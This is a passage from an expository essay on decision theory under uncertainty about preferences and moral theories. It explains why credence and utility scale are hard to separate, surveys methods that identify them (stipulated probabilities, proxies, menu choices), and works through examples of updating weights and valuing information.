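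The comparison has limits. Marginal utility depends on how well off people are, so the risk-neutral probability of a flood falls if households become richer in flood years, even if their beliefs stay the same. In the loudness model, by contrast, each hypothesis has a fixed scale. More importantly, traders can measure prizes in different states in dollars, and the price of a dollar in each state is public, whereas no market sells a contract that pays out if utilitarianism is true.

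### Mixing probability and utility

Savage's agent ranks acts, which assign an outcome to every state. In the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, an agent instead ranks events, including its own actions. The central condition, which Bolker (1998) calls averaging in *The Logic of Decision*, applies to two events that can't both happen. If the agent prefers the first to the second, it must rank "one or the other" between them.

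Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms guarantee a representation by a ratio of two measures. A measure assigns numbers to events so that the number for "one or the other" is the sum of the two separate numbers. The value of an event *E* is then

*V*(*E*) = *Q*(*E*) / *P*(*E*)

where *P* is probability and *Q* is probability times expected utility. We can now replace *P* with *aP* + *bQ*, and *Q* with *cP* + *dQ*. The new value of an event is (*c* + *dV*)/(*a* + *bV*), which increases with the old value as long as *ad* is greater than *bc* and the new probabilities are positive. Every event keeps its place in the ranking. If *b* is 0, only the utilities change, by a positive affine transformation. Otherwise the probabilities change too.

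Abram Demski illustrates this in *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex*. An agent can go left or right and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In L-world, going left is worth 1 and going right −1. In R-world, going left is worth −0.5 and going right 0.5. The agent hasn't decided yet, so each combination has a probability of 1/4. Demski mixes the two measures by rotating them through 30 degrees, but a simpler mixture, which replaces *P* with *P* − *Q*/2 and leaves *Q* alone, has a similar effect:

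| Event | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left in R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right in L-world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right in R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Left overall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| Right overall | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

The agent still goes left. But the probability of being in L-world, which was 1/2 whichever way the agent went, is now 0.29 given that the agent goes left and 0.67 given that it goes right. Bad outcomes are now more probable and good ones less probable, much as the probability of a flood implied by market prices is higher than the probability in forecasts.

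A commenter on the post found it strange that an agent's action would be correlated with a hidden fact. Requiring that the agent's choice give no evidence about which world it is in rules out this mixture and every other mixture in this example that changes the probabilities. Demski agrees that the correlation is weird, but thinks that axioms that exclude such mixtures, such as Savage's, are cheating.

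Demski credits the observation behind the example to Vladimir Nesov, who proposed in 2009 representing a preference relation by a pair of probability measures. One is the ordinary probability. The other, which Nesov called "shouldness", is calculated by adding a constant to make every utility positive, multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility, and rescaling the products to sum to one. In the example, adding 2 to the original values makes them 3, 1.5, 1 and 2.5, so the shouldness of going left is 4.5/8, or 0.5625. Dividing this by the probability of going left, 0.5, gives 1.125. The same calculation for going right gives 0.4375/0.5, or 0.875, so left is again better. An agent can update both measures on evidence in the same way, and Nesov concluded that the prior is as much a part of the agent's preferences as its utilities are.

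Shouldness resembles the weight, since both multiply a probability by something taken from a utility function. The weight uses only the function's scale, whereas shouldness uses the utility of each outcome. The loudness model also excludes Demski's kind of mixing, because its hypotheses rank lotteries with known chances. For example, an even chance of outcomes worth 1 and −1 is as good as a sure outcome worth 0. The mixture leaves 0 at 0 but changes 1 to 2 and −1 to −0.67, which average 0.67, so the lottery would become better than the sure outcome. For Fallenstein and Stiennon's agent, we can therefore only trade credence against scale.

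### Agents with more than one prior

So far, agents have had a single probability distribution. Some decision theorists instead model uncertainty with a set of distributions, and suppose that a cautious agent values each act at its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, a rule called maxmin expected utility. The decision theorist Robert Nau held that such models face the same problem. Baccelli agreed in a 2017 paper, but argued two years later that they are less exposed to it.

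With only one distribution, we can divide the new probabilities by their total, *N*, because *N* is the same for every act. A cautious agent may use different distributions to evaluate different acts. The rescaling then preserves its choices only if *N* is the same for all those distributions.

Suppose an agent's credence in hypothesis 2 ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, and both scales are 1. We offer it a bet that yields the best outcome if hypothesis 2 is correct and the worst otherwise. The bet's lowest value is 0.3, so the agent prefers a 32% chance of the best outcome whichever hypothesis is correct, which is worth 0.32. We now double the credences in hypothesis 2, halve its utilities, and make each distribution sum to one again by dividing by 1.3 at the low end of the range and 1.5 at the high end. The lowest value of the bet is now 0.231 and that of the 32% chance is 0.213, so the agent takes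 the bet. The two descriptions predict different choices, so we can tell them apart.

Baccelli proves that no rescaling works if the set contains as many linearly independent distributions as there are states, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. One of his examples, with three states and three distributions, fails this condition because the second distribution is the average of the other two, and an alternative set of probabilities fits the same choices. Even then, the choices rule out some alternatives, which they never do for an agent with a single distribution that gives every state a positive probability. The same reasoning covers several other models, including Choquet expected utility, in which a state's weight depends on how its outcome ranks among the act's other outcomes.

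The proof assumes that utilities may depend on the state but not also on which act the agent chose. Without that assumption, we could rescale separately for each act and the problem would return. Baccelli also warns that a set of distributions inferred from choices may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs. Under the same assumptions, the problem remains unsolvable for agents that maximise expected utility with one prior, the kind of agent that has loudness weights.

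## Observations that would separate probability from scale

Suppose two agents, Ruth and Omar, are choosing among A, B and C. Both give hypothesis 1 a scale of 1. Ruth has a credence of 0.4 in hypothesis 2 and gives it a scale of 2, while Omar has a credence of 0.1 in it and gives it a scale of 12. Both therefore put a weight of 4/7 on hypothesis 2, so they make the same choices from every set of options. Economists and philosophers have proposed several other kinds of data for telling such agents apart, but most are harder to get when the uncertainty is about preferences than when it is about health or the weather.

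### Stipulating the probabilities

We can ask Ruth and Omar what they would choose if the hypotheses had probabilities that we specify. Suppose one plan gives the best outcome if hypothesis 1 is correct and the worst otherwise, and another plan does the same for hypothesis 2. We tell Ruth to assume that hypothesis 2 has probability *q*, and vary *q* until she is indifferent between the plans. This happens when (1 − *q*) × 1 = *q* × 2, so *q* is 1/3. Omar is indifferent when *q* is 1/13. The scale of hypothesis 2 is therefore 2 for Ruth and 12 for Omar, relative to a scale of 1 for hypothesis 1. Their actual choices show that, for both of them, credence times scale for hypothesis 2 and hypothesis 1 is in the ratio 4 to 3. Dividing by the scales gives odds on hypothesis 2 of 2 to 3 for Ruth and 1 to 9 for Omar, or credences of 0.4 and 0.1.

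In their 1980 working paper *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler proved a general version of this. Their agent has two rankings. The first is the usual ranking of acts, which specify what happens under each hypothesis but leave the agent to judge how probable each hypothesis is. The second is a ranking of lotteries over hypothesis-outcome pairs, where each lottery specifies the probabilities of the hypotheses.

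The theorem assumes that both rankings satisfy the four axioms, that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, and that the rankings agree in the way described below. Then there are a probability *P*(*i*) for each hypothesis and a utility *u*(*i*, *x*) for each hypothesis-outcome pair such that the agent ranks acts by

Σ *P*(*i*) × *a*(*i*, *x*) × *u*(*i*, *x*)

and lotteries over pairs by

Σ *b*(*i*, *x*) × *u*(*i*, *x*)

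Here *a*(*i*, *x*) is the chance of outcome *x* if hypothesis *i* is correct, and *b*(*i*, *x*) is the stipulated probability of the pair. The same function *u* appears in both formulas and is unique up to one positive affine transformation of the whole function, so the relative scales are fixed.

The required agreement is the Consistency Axiom. It applies to two lotteries that give every hypothesis a positive probability and differ only in what happens under hypothesis *i*. Removing the stipulated probabilities turns them into two acts. If the agent prefers the first act to the second, it must also prefer the first lottery to the second. For example, if Ruth would rather have C than A under hypothesis 2, she must still prefer C when we stipulate that hypothesis 2 has a probability of 0.7. The converse must also hold, except for a hypothesis that makes no difference to the agent's actual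 choices but would if we stipulated that it might be correct. The theorem gives such a hypothesis a probability of zero.

The probabilities are unique if, for every hypothesis, the agent cares about what happens when we stipulate that the hypothesis might be correct. This condition excludes a hypothesis on which all outcomes are equally good. Even with these data, we can't find out how much credence an agent has in such a hypothesis.

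*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* applies the theorem to moral theories. Its Expected Moral Value Theorem also assumes that every theory satisfies the four axioms and ranks some options above others, and that the ranking of lotteries over pairs satisfies the unanimity condition. Each *u*(*i*, *x*) then represents the corresponding theory's ranking, and the overall ranking maximises expected value. The paper defines credences and intertheoretic comparisons as whatever this representation gives.

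Riedener shows how someone could use the result to decide whether to become a vegan. They are sure that only welfare matters, but not whether an animal's welfare matters as much as a human's or half as much. Becoming a vegan would raise animal welfare by some amount and lower human welfare by 60% of that amount. We need three kinds of judgment from them:

- Within each theory, they compare the death of a bear called Bruin with a chance that a woman called Maria dies. On one theory his death is as bad as hers, and on the other it is as bad as a 50% chance of hers.
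- Supposing the theories to be equally likely, they find it equally bad for Maria to die only if the first theory is true and for her to die only if the second is. Human welfare therefore has the same value on both.
- Given their actual uncertainty, they find it equally bad for two people to die only if the first theory is true and for one person to die only if the second is. Their credence in the first theory is therefore half their credence in the second, or 1/3 against 2/3.

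If the gain in animal welfare is 1 unit, becoming vegan is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the first theory and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on the second. For someone who gives the theories probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the average is 0.4/3 − 0.2/3 = 1/15, so they should become vegan even though they think it is probably worse.

The method seems to assume we already understand what it means for a moral theory to have a probability of 1/2. Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true theory with a quantum device whose chances we know. We can then assume that a reasonable person's credences would match those chances.

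### Preferring one hypothesis to be true

The second ranking has to cover lotteries with different stipulated probabilities, including ones in which a single hypothesis is certain. It must therefore rank "hypothesis 1 is correct and A happens" against "hypothesis 2 is correct and A happens". In effect, the agent must say which hypothesis, if either, it would prefer to be true. Suppose an agent unsure whether to maximise paperclips or staples has just filled a warehouse with paperclips. It would need a view about how much worse things are if staples are what matters. But it can't affect which hypothesis is correct, and it may be hard to see what it could base such a view on.

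Riedener thinks comparisons of value between theories make sense. If helping an animal is better on one theory than on another, it seems right to value the help more when we are certain of the first theory than when we are certain of the second.

These comparisons also let us check whether the agent takes the stated probabilities at face value. Suppose Nadia gives both hypotheses a scale of 1 but doubles the stated odds of hypothesis 2, so she treats a probability of 1/2 as 2/3. She chooses exactly as Ruth would as long as the stated probabilities are the same for all her options. But Nadia might be indifferent about which hypothesis is correct both when she will get the best outcome under the correct one and when she will get the worst. Ruth can't be indifferent in both cases, because the gap between the best and worst outcomes is twice as large for her under hypothesis 2. If Nadia is indifferent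 in both cases, her doubling of the odds violates independence, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, used less demanding data. They required the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences given one hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State-Dependent Continuous Utility*, adapted their method to outcomes such as sums of money, without lotteries. If the agent only compares acts under that one distribution, we don't need to ask which hypothesis it would prefer to be true.

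But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this method depends on choosing an arbitrary auxiliary probability, and so doesn't guarantee unique probabilities. In Nadia's case, for example, with one stipulated distribution we again observe only products, this time of stipulated probability and scale. We can divide by the probability we stated, but if she used a different one, we get the wrong scale and then the wrong credence.

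All these methods rely on hypothetical choices, which Tsakas considers cumbersome in practice. For moral theories, hypothetical choices are the only option, because nobody can make utilitarianism 50% likely and observe what people choose. People may also be unable to say what they would choose. Brian Hedden, a philosopher, reports few if any direct intuitions about which options are better under moral uncertainty, and suspects that most people are like him. Riedener is more optimistic and expects that most people who are unsure about the value of equality would still prefer an equal distribution to a grossly unequal one with slightly more total welfare. He suggests that where people have no intuitions, there may be no fact about which option is better.

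That reply seems right for rough comparisons. It also means that answers to hypothetical questions may narrow the relative scale only to a range. If Ruth can say only that her point of indifference lies between 1/4 and 1/2, the scale of hypothesis 2 is between 1 and 3, and her credence in it is between 0.31 and 0.57.

### Bets in a neutral prize

We could also try to measure someone's credences in the hypotheses by offering bets on them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined credences by betting prices, so that someone has a credence of 0.25 in rain if they are indifferent between £1 if it rains and 25p for certain. This again requires money to be worth the same whether or not it rains. Frank Ramsey called events that meet this condition "ethically neutral". Hypotheses about what one ought to want are unlikely to be ethically neutral, but perhaps we could choose a prize that is worth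 the same under every hypothesis.

Suppose the prize is a box of chocolates, which Ruth and Omar would receive on top of whatever else happens. The box is worth a fifth of the gap between the worst and best outcomes under hypothesis 1, and a twentieth of it under hypothesis 2.

| | Credence × scale × value of box, hypothesis 1 | Credence × scale × value of box, hypothesis 2 | Betting odds on hypothesis 1 |
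|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 3 to 1 |
| Omar | 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 12 × 0.05 = 0.06 | 3 to 1 |

If we treated the box as neutral, we would wrongly conclude that Ruth and Omar both have a credence of 0.75 in hypothesis 1. For a prize to be neutral for Ruth, it would have to be worth twice as large a fraction of the gap under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 2. For Omar, the fraction would have to be twelve times as large. So, as with Savage's method, we would already need to know the relative scale to pick a neutral prize.

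The problem is less serious for an agent with interests of its own. A financial adviser may be unsure whether a client cares more about income or security. If we pay the adviser £10 for correctly guessing what the client will say, the money is probably worth about the same to the adviser whatever the client wants, because the adviser can spend it. These bets would reveal the adviser's credences. The investments the adviser chooses for the client would reveal the weights, and dividing the weights by the credences would give the scales. But an agent that cares only about satisfying the correct hypothesis has no private use for £10, so the value of any prize to it depends on which hypothesis is correct.

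### Identification by proxy

Tsakas's method avoids comparing prizes across states. In the earlier example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover, and her insurance purchases fit many beliefs about his chances. Suppose he is in a drug trial without knowing it, and she knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. We ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he stays paralysed. We pay her for the accuracy of the first answer only if he recovers, and for the second only if he doesn't.

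A dollar may be worth more to her if he recovers, but this affects every possible payment for the first answer equally, so she does best to answer truthfully. The same is true of the second answer. Say she answers 80% and 40%. If *r* is her overall probability that he recovers, then

0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5

so *r* is 0.25. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 0.1. This is the probability of recovery she would have without the trial. Savage's method gave 0.9. Once we know that her belief is 0.1, her insurance purchases imply that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

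The trial serves as what Tsakas calls a proxy. A proxy must meet four conditions:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he got.
- Some event involving the proxy, here getting the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts a known objective probability for the proxy, here 50%.
- Her beliefs about the proxy given the different states are linearly independent. With two states, this just means that she thinks the treatment and the recovery are related.

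Her answers let us test the last condition if we accept the first, but no choices can confirm the other three. Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, which replaces an implausible assumption with a more plausible one about something else.

The method can work for uncertainty about another person's tastes. Suppose Ruth is choosing for a customer and could ask him which hypothesis is correct. Her conditional bets show that she expects his answer to be right nine times in ten under either hypothesis. If she also knows that 42% of similar customers give answer 2, her credence *c* in hypothesis 2 must satisfy 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.42, so *c* is 0.4. If Omar had a credence of 0.1 and thought the answers as reliable as Ruth does, he would expect answer 2 only 18% of the time, so he couldn't accept the 42% figure.

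The first condition can fail if the scale is uncertain. A customer with more at stake may answer more carefully. Ruth would then care about the answer even after learning which hypothesis is correct, because the answer would be evidence about how much the outcome matters.

Moral theories are harder because there is no population in which a known share of cases is utilitarian, but Tsakas describes a way to construct a proxy with a known probability. For each expert's prediction about the husband, we put a ball in an urn, green for recovery and red for paralysis. We then add some meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draw one ball. The wife learns its colour and what share of the balls of that colour represent real predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball represents a real prediction. She only has to think that the experts' predictions contain some information, not that the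 experts are good.

We could fill such an urn with philosophers' verdicts. But each payment still depends on learning which state holds, and we are unlikely to learn which moral theory is true in time to pay anyone. We would have to rely on unpaid answers, though these would be about evidence and wouldn't require comparing stakes between theories.

### Influence over the state

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed using a different kind of choice, in which the agent can affect which state occurs. Such choices are evidence of how the agent compares the states. For example, the wife might pay for treatment that makes her husband's recovery more likely. If we promise her enough money in the event that he stays paralysed, she may no longer be willing to pay for the treatment, which suggests that she would then be equally well off in both states. With several such combinations of payments,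 we can compare utility differences across the states.

Tsakas notes that this works only for states that are not yet settled. It can't work in the loudness model, because no strategy in that model affects which hypothesis is correct. If an agent can change someone's preferences, as a recommendation system might, its efforts to do so would be informative.

### Agents that violate independence

We can also learn more from ordinary choices if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility with a single prior. Mononen proves this in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* for a large family of rules called dual-self expected utility. Under these rules, the agent chooses as though one self picked a set of probability distributions from a collection to make an option look good, and a second self then evaluated the option by the worst distribution in that set. If the collection contains only one set,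 this is the cautious maxmin rule.

Suppose Ruth becomes cautious and has a range of credences instead of a single one. The worst outcome is worth 0 under both hypotheses, and the best is worth 1 under hypothesis 1 and 2 under hypothesis 2. A plan that gives her a chance *x* of the best outcome if hypothesis 1 is correct, and a chance *y* if hypothesis 2 is, is then worth *x* and 2*y* respectively. When *x* is twice *y*, these values are equal, so her uncertainty about the credences doesn't matter. We can recognise such a plan from her choices because mixing any two options with it in the same proportion never changes which of the two she prefers. If the plan with chances of 0.4 and 0.2 and the plan with chances of 0.8 and 0.4 both have this property, an extra 0.4 under hypothesis 1 is worth as much to her as an extra 0.2 under hypothesis 2, so the scale of hypothesis 2 is twice that of hypothesis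 1.

Mononen shows that choices fix both the utilities and the range of probabilities when the uncertainty is "full-dimensional". With two hypotheses, any range of credences is enough. With three, if the agent is unsure about hypotheses 1 and 2 but certain that hypothesis 3 has a credence of exactly 0.2, we can't separate credence from scale between hypothesis 3 and the other two.

Several collections of distributions can fit the same choices. Mononen argues that Drèze's theorems and Baccelli's 2019 result about agents with several priors are wrong because they don't account for this non-uniqueness. Mononen uses only representations with the smallest range of distributions that fits the choices. For the maxmin rule, full-dimensional uncertainty then amounts to having as many linearly independent distributions as states. This was also Baccelli's condition, but Mononen requires the distributions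 to belong to the smallest range.

Mononen calls the failure under expected utility a "knife-edge case". This is true mathematically, but the agents in that case are exactly those that satisfy independence, which many decision theorists regard as a requirement of rationality. An agent with credences between 0.399 and 0.401 would also be very hard to distinguish in practice from one with a credence of 0.4. This method, too, needs the comparisons that seemed odd earlier. Under the maxmin rule, adding a constant to every utility under one hypothesis can change the agent's choices, so the agent must have a view about how the worst outcome under one hypothesis compares in value with the worst under another.

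### How often each option is chosen

The methods so far apply to an agent that chooses before it knows which hypothesis is correct. Suppose instead that the agent faces the same decision many times, the correct hypothesis varies between occasions, and the agent learns which one is correct before each choice. Ruth will then take C from the set {A, C} 40% of the time, if her credences match the actual frequencies. Omar will take C 10% of the time.

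These frequencies don't depend on scale. Under hypothesis 2, Ruth prefers C to A whether the difference is 1 unit or 1,000, so multiplying her utilities doesn't change how often she chooses C.

If people choose only among sure outcomes, the frequencies of their choices may not reveal how common each preference relation is. In one population, half the people might rank four outcomes in the order K, L, M, N and the other half in the order L, K, N, M. In another, half might have the order K, L, N, M and half L, K, M, N. In both populations, half prefer K to L, half prefer M to N, and everyone prefers K and L to the other two. The choice frequencies are therefore the same in both populations for every set of outcomes we could offer.

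Choices between lotteries can distinguish these populations. We offer each person a choice of four coin tosses, one for each combination of K or L on heads and M or N on tails. Someone who satisfies independence chooses the toss that gives their preferred outcome on both heads and tails, so one choice reveals two preferences. In the first population, half the people choose K with M and half choose L with N. In the second, half choose K with N and half choose L with M.

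Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximises expected utility, the frequencies with which people choose lotteries fit only one distribution over preference relations. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin 2020) shows that this result can fail without independence. In one of Lin's examples, two preference relations agree about which lotteries are better than a certain prize. Swapping how they rank the lotteries below that prize gives two new relations. An even mixture of the new relations produces the same frequencies as an even mixture of the old ones. Lin also shows that a population with no expected utility maximisers can produce exactly the same frequencies as a population of expected utility maximisers.

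### Choosing menus first

People often choose a set of options before they know what they will want from it, as when they book a restaurant. In 1979 David Kreps showed when preferences over such sets, or menus, fit an agent that expects to learn its tastes before choosing. Suppose Ruth and Omar choose a menu, learn which hypothesis is correct, and then take the best option on the menu. The value of a menu is the weighted average of the best normalised utility it offers under each hypothesis, with weights of 3/7 and 4/7.

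| Menu | Choice under hypothesis 1 | Choice under hypothesis 2 | Value to both Ruth and Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | A | A | 0.43 |
| {B} | B | B | 0.63 |
| {C} | C | C | 0.57 |
| {B, C} | B | C | 0.74 |
| {A, B} | A | B | 0.89 |
| {A, C} | A | C | 1.00 |
| {A, B, C} | A | C | 1.00 |

B is the best single option, but adding it to {A, C} has no value because the agent would not choose it under either hypothesis.

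Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended the theory to menus of lotteries in 2001 and showed that the agent's preferences over these menus determine which preference relations it considers possible. Choices between individual options don't always determine this. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gave each option the same value as weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But the better of F and G is worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 under the three hypotheses, so the menu {F, G} is worth 0.66 with the first set of weights and 0.70 with the second.

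But Ruth and Omar assign the same value to each menu, since their weights are the same. We can still infer only the product of credence and scale from preferences over menus.

David Ahn and Todd Sarver combined the two kinds of data in a 2013 model, where we observe which menus an agent prefers and then how often it picks each option from a menu. The menu preferences give products of probability and scale in the ratio 4 to 3 for both Ruth and Omar. The choice frequencies give odds on hypothesis 2 of 40 to 60 for Ruth and 10 to 90 for Omar. Dividing the product ratio by the odds gives a scale of 2 for Ruth and 12 for Omar, so we have recovered everything that distinguishes them.

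This requires the agent to predict its own later choices correctly. Ahn and Sarver's conditions link the two kinds of data, roughly by requiring that adding an option improves a menu exactly when the agent will sometimes choose that option. If Ruth expects hypothesis 2 to be correct 40% of the time but it is correct only 20% of the time, we would divide 4/3 by 1/4 and conclude that its scale is 5.3 instead of 2.

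Someone who books restaurants every week and doesn't know what they will feel like eating could supply both kinds of data. Someone unsure which moral theory is true could not, because the true theory doesn't vary from week to week and they are unlikely to learn which it is before choosing. A company that designs a product for many users is in between. It decides which options to offer before it knows who will use them, and then sees how often users pick each one. The frequencies show how common each set of tastes is. Together with the company's decisions about what to offer, they show how the company weighs a gain to one kind of user against a gain to another, but not whether those users have equally strong preferences.

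## How evidence changes the weights

When an agent gets evidence about which preferences are correct, it updates its credences by Bayes' theorem. It multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is correct, and then rescales the results to sum to one. If each hypothesis has a single fixed scale, the agent can update the weights in the same way, without knowing the credences or scales behind them.

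### The update rule

Write P(*e* | *m*) for the likelihood of evidence *e* under hypothesis *m*. Once the evidence arrives, the credence in *m* becomes P(*m*) × P(*e* | *m*) / P(*e*). To get the new weight, we multiply this by scale(*u*ₘ) and divide by the total for all hypotheses. P(*e*) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels. P(*m*) × scale(*u*ₘ) is the old weight times *Z*, and *Z* cancels as well, which leaves

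L(*m* | *e*) = L(*m*) × P(*e* | *m*) / Σ L(*n*) × P(*e* | *n*)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses *n*.

Take the choice between A, B and C, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and a scale of 2 for hypothesis 2. The agent then gets evidence that is four times as likely under hypothesis 2:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weight before | 0.43 | 0.57 |
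| Likelihood of the evidence | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Credence after | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weight after | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Multiplying the old weights by the likelihoods gives the last row, with odds of 16 to 3 on hypothesis 2. Updating the credences and then applying the scales gives the same odds. The weight of hypothesis 2 is now above 2/3, so the agent switches from B to C.

Omar has a credence of 0.1 in hypothesis 2 and gives it a scale of 12. His weight on it also rises from 0.57 to 0.84, although his credence rises only to 0.31. He and Ruth therefore keep making the same choices as long as they see the same evidence and agree about its likelihoods.

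A hypothesis on which all outcomes are equally good always has a weight of 0. Arguments that nothing matters could therefore raise an agent's credence in that hypothesis from 50% to 99% without changing any of its choices, provided the ratios between its credences in the remaining hypotheses stayed the same.

### Evidence about the scale

The rule can fail when a preference relation has more than one possible scale. Suppose we split hypothesis 2 into two versions that rank all options alike, one with a scale of 3 and one with a scale of 1. The agent has a credence of 0.2 in each, so the mean scale is still 2 and the weight of the shared ranking is still 4/7. The agent then observes evidence that would be impossible if the version with a scale of 1 were correct and certain if either of the other possibilities were.

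| | Credence | Scale | Credence × scale before | Credence × scale after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 2, large scale | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 2, small scale | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The two rankings now have equal products, so the weight of hypothesis 2 is 0.5 and B is the best option. The two versions of hypothesis 2 were equally credible, so the ordinary likelihood of the evidence under it is 1/2. An agent that had kept only the weights 3/7 and 4/7 would multiply 4/7 by 1/2 and rescale, getting a weight of 0.4, which makes A the best option. The agent would also get 0.4 if the evidence had ruled out the large scale instead, although the correct weight would then be 0.25.

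Averaging the likelihoods in proportion to credence times scale fixes the problem. The large-scale version accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 under hypothesis 2, so the averaged likelihood is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. Multiplying 4/7 by 0.75 gives 3/7, the same as for hypothesis 1, so the weight is 0.5.

To calculate this average, the agent has to remember how the weight of each ranking divides among the possible scales. The simplest method is to keep a separate weight for every combination of ranking and scale, here 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. The agent updates each weight by its ordinary likelihood, then adds up the weights for each ranking before choosing. One number per preference relation is enough for choosing among options that don't depend on the evidence, but learning may require one for each utility function the agent finds credible. The original rule still works if the likelihood of the evidence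 depends only on which ranking is correct.

Evidence can change a weight without changing the credence in the ranking. For example, a test might read "high" if the large-scale version is correct, "low" if the small-scale version is, and either with equal probability if hypothesis 1 is. Either reading leaves the credence in hypothesis 2's ranking at 0.4, but a high reading raises its weight to 0.67 and a low reading lowers it to 0.40.

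In moral philosophy, MacAskill and colleagues describe two ways of coming to believe that all animals matter equally. They start from an ordinary morality on which a unit of human welfare is worth 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare is worth 1. Someone who holds this view could either raise the value of animal welfare to 10,000 or lower the value of human welfare to 1. The first theory is the second amplified by a factor of 10,000.

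In their example, Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal he would enjoy less. Ordinary morality favours the chicken by 89 units. The large-scale theory, which raises the value of animals, favours the vegetarian meal by 9,910 units, and the small-scale theory, which lowers the value of humans, favours it by only about 0.99. If Harry has 98% credence in ordinary morality and 1% in each of the others, the vegetarian meal is better in expectation, by about 99 units to 87. An argument that refutes the small-scale theory shouldn't change his choice, but one that refutes the large-scale theory should make him choose the chicken. Each argument cuts his credence in animal equality by about half. If he used that ordinary likelihood to update a single weight on animal equality, he would choose the chicken after hearing either argument.

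### What information is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, because whatever the agent learns, it can still take the option it would have chosen anyway. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions for this result. The agent's acts must not affect which state of the world holds, it must later choose as it now plans to, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution that is additive over infinite sequences of events. The loudness model treats the correct hypothesis as one more fact about the world, so under these conditions the theorem also covers evidence about preferences.

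An agent can use the weights to calculate correctly how much to pay for such evidence. With the utilities under hypothesis 2 doubled, an agent that learns which hypothesis is correct gets a utility of 1 or 2, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Without that information its best option is B, worth 0.88, so the information is worth 0.52. With the weights and normalised utilities, the agent gets 1 with the information and 0.63 without it, a gain of 0.37. The two gains differ by a factor of 1.4, which is *Z*, as do all other values, including fees. A fee of 0.45 in the original units is 0.32 in the rescaled ones, so the information is worth buying on either calculation.

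Compared with B, knowing the truth raises normalised utility by 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and by 0.2 under hypothesis 2. Averaging these improvements by the weights gives the correct value, 0.37. Averaging them by the credences mixes the two calculations and gives 0.44, so the agent would overvalue the information.

MacAskill and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to a charitable foundation that can give $10 million to either malaria prevention or a campaign to get hens out of cages. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that the hen campaign has no value, but has 1% credence in a view on which it is worth 3.8 million years of healthy life. They assume that a year of human life has the same value on both views. The malaria grant therefore has the higher expected value, at 100,000 years compared with 38,000. There is a 1% chance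 that learning the truth would show the campaign to be better by 3.7 million years, so the information is worth 37,000 years of healthy life, or $3.7 million at the malaria grant's cost of $100 per year.

If the two grants are the only outcomes, the scales are 100,000 on the view that cages don't matter and 3.7 million on the view that they do. Multiplying these by the credences of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 99,000 and 37,000, which add up to 136,000. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The malaria grant is worth 0.73 and full information is worth 1, a gain of 0.27. Multiplying that gain by 136,000 gives 37,000 again.

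The weights also determine how reliable a source must be to be worth consulting. The leader should switch grants when the weight of the view that cages matter passes one half. Hearing that philosophers support that view multiplies its odds by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability that their majority opinion is right. The view starts with a weight of 0.27, so *r* must be above 0.73. This fits the results that MacAskill and colleagues calculate from credences, in which the philosophers' opinion is worth about $2.3 million if it is 90% reliable, about $300,000 at 75%, and nothing at 70%.

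These figures depend heavily on the common unit. In another of their examples, a student can become a lawyer and support 22 relatives, or do aid work and save 100 strangers. Her credence is 95% that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% that they matter equally. MacAskill and colleagues hold the value of benefits to her family constant across the two views, and conclude that she should be willing to spend about sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics if that would settle the question. If we instead hold the value of benefits to strangers constant, the stakes on the impartial view are a hundred times smaller, and she should be willing to spend about three and a half months, even though her credences and both rankings are unchanged. Someone who doubts that theories share a unit should therefore doubt any precise figure for the value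 of moral study, even if they accept the credences.

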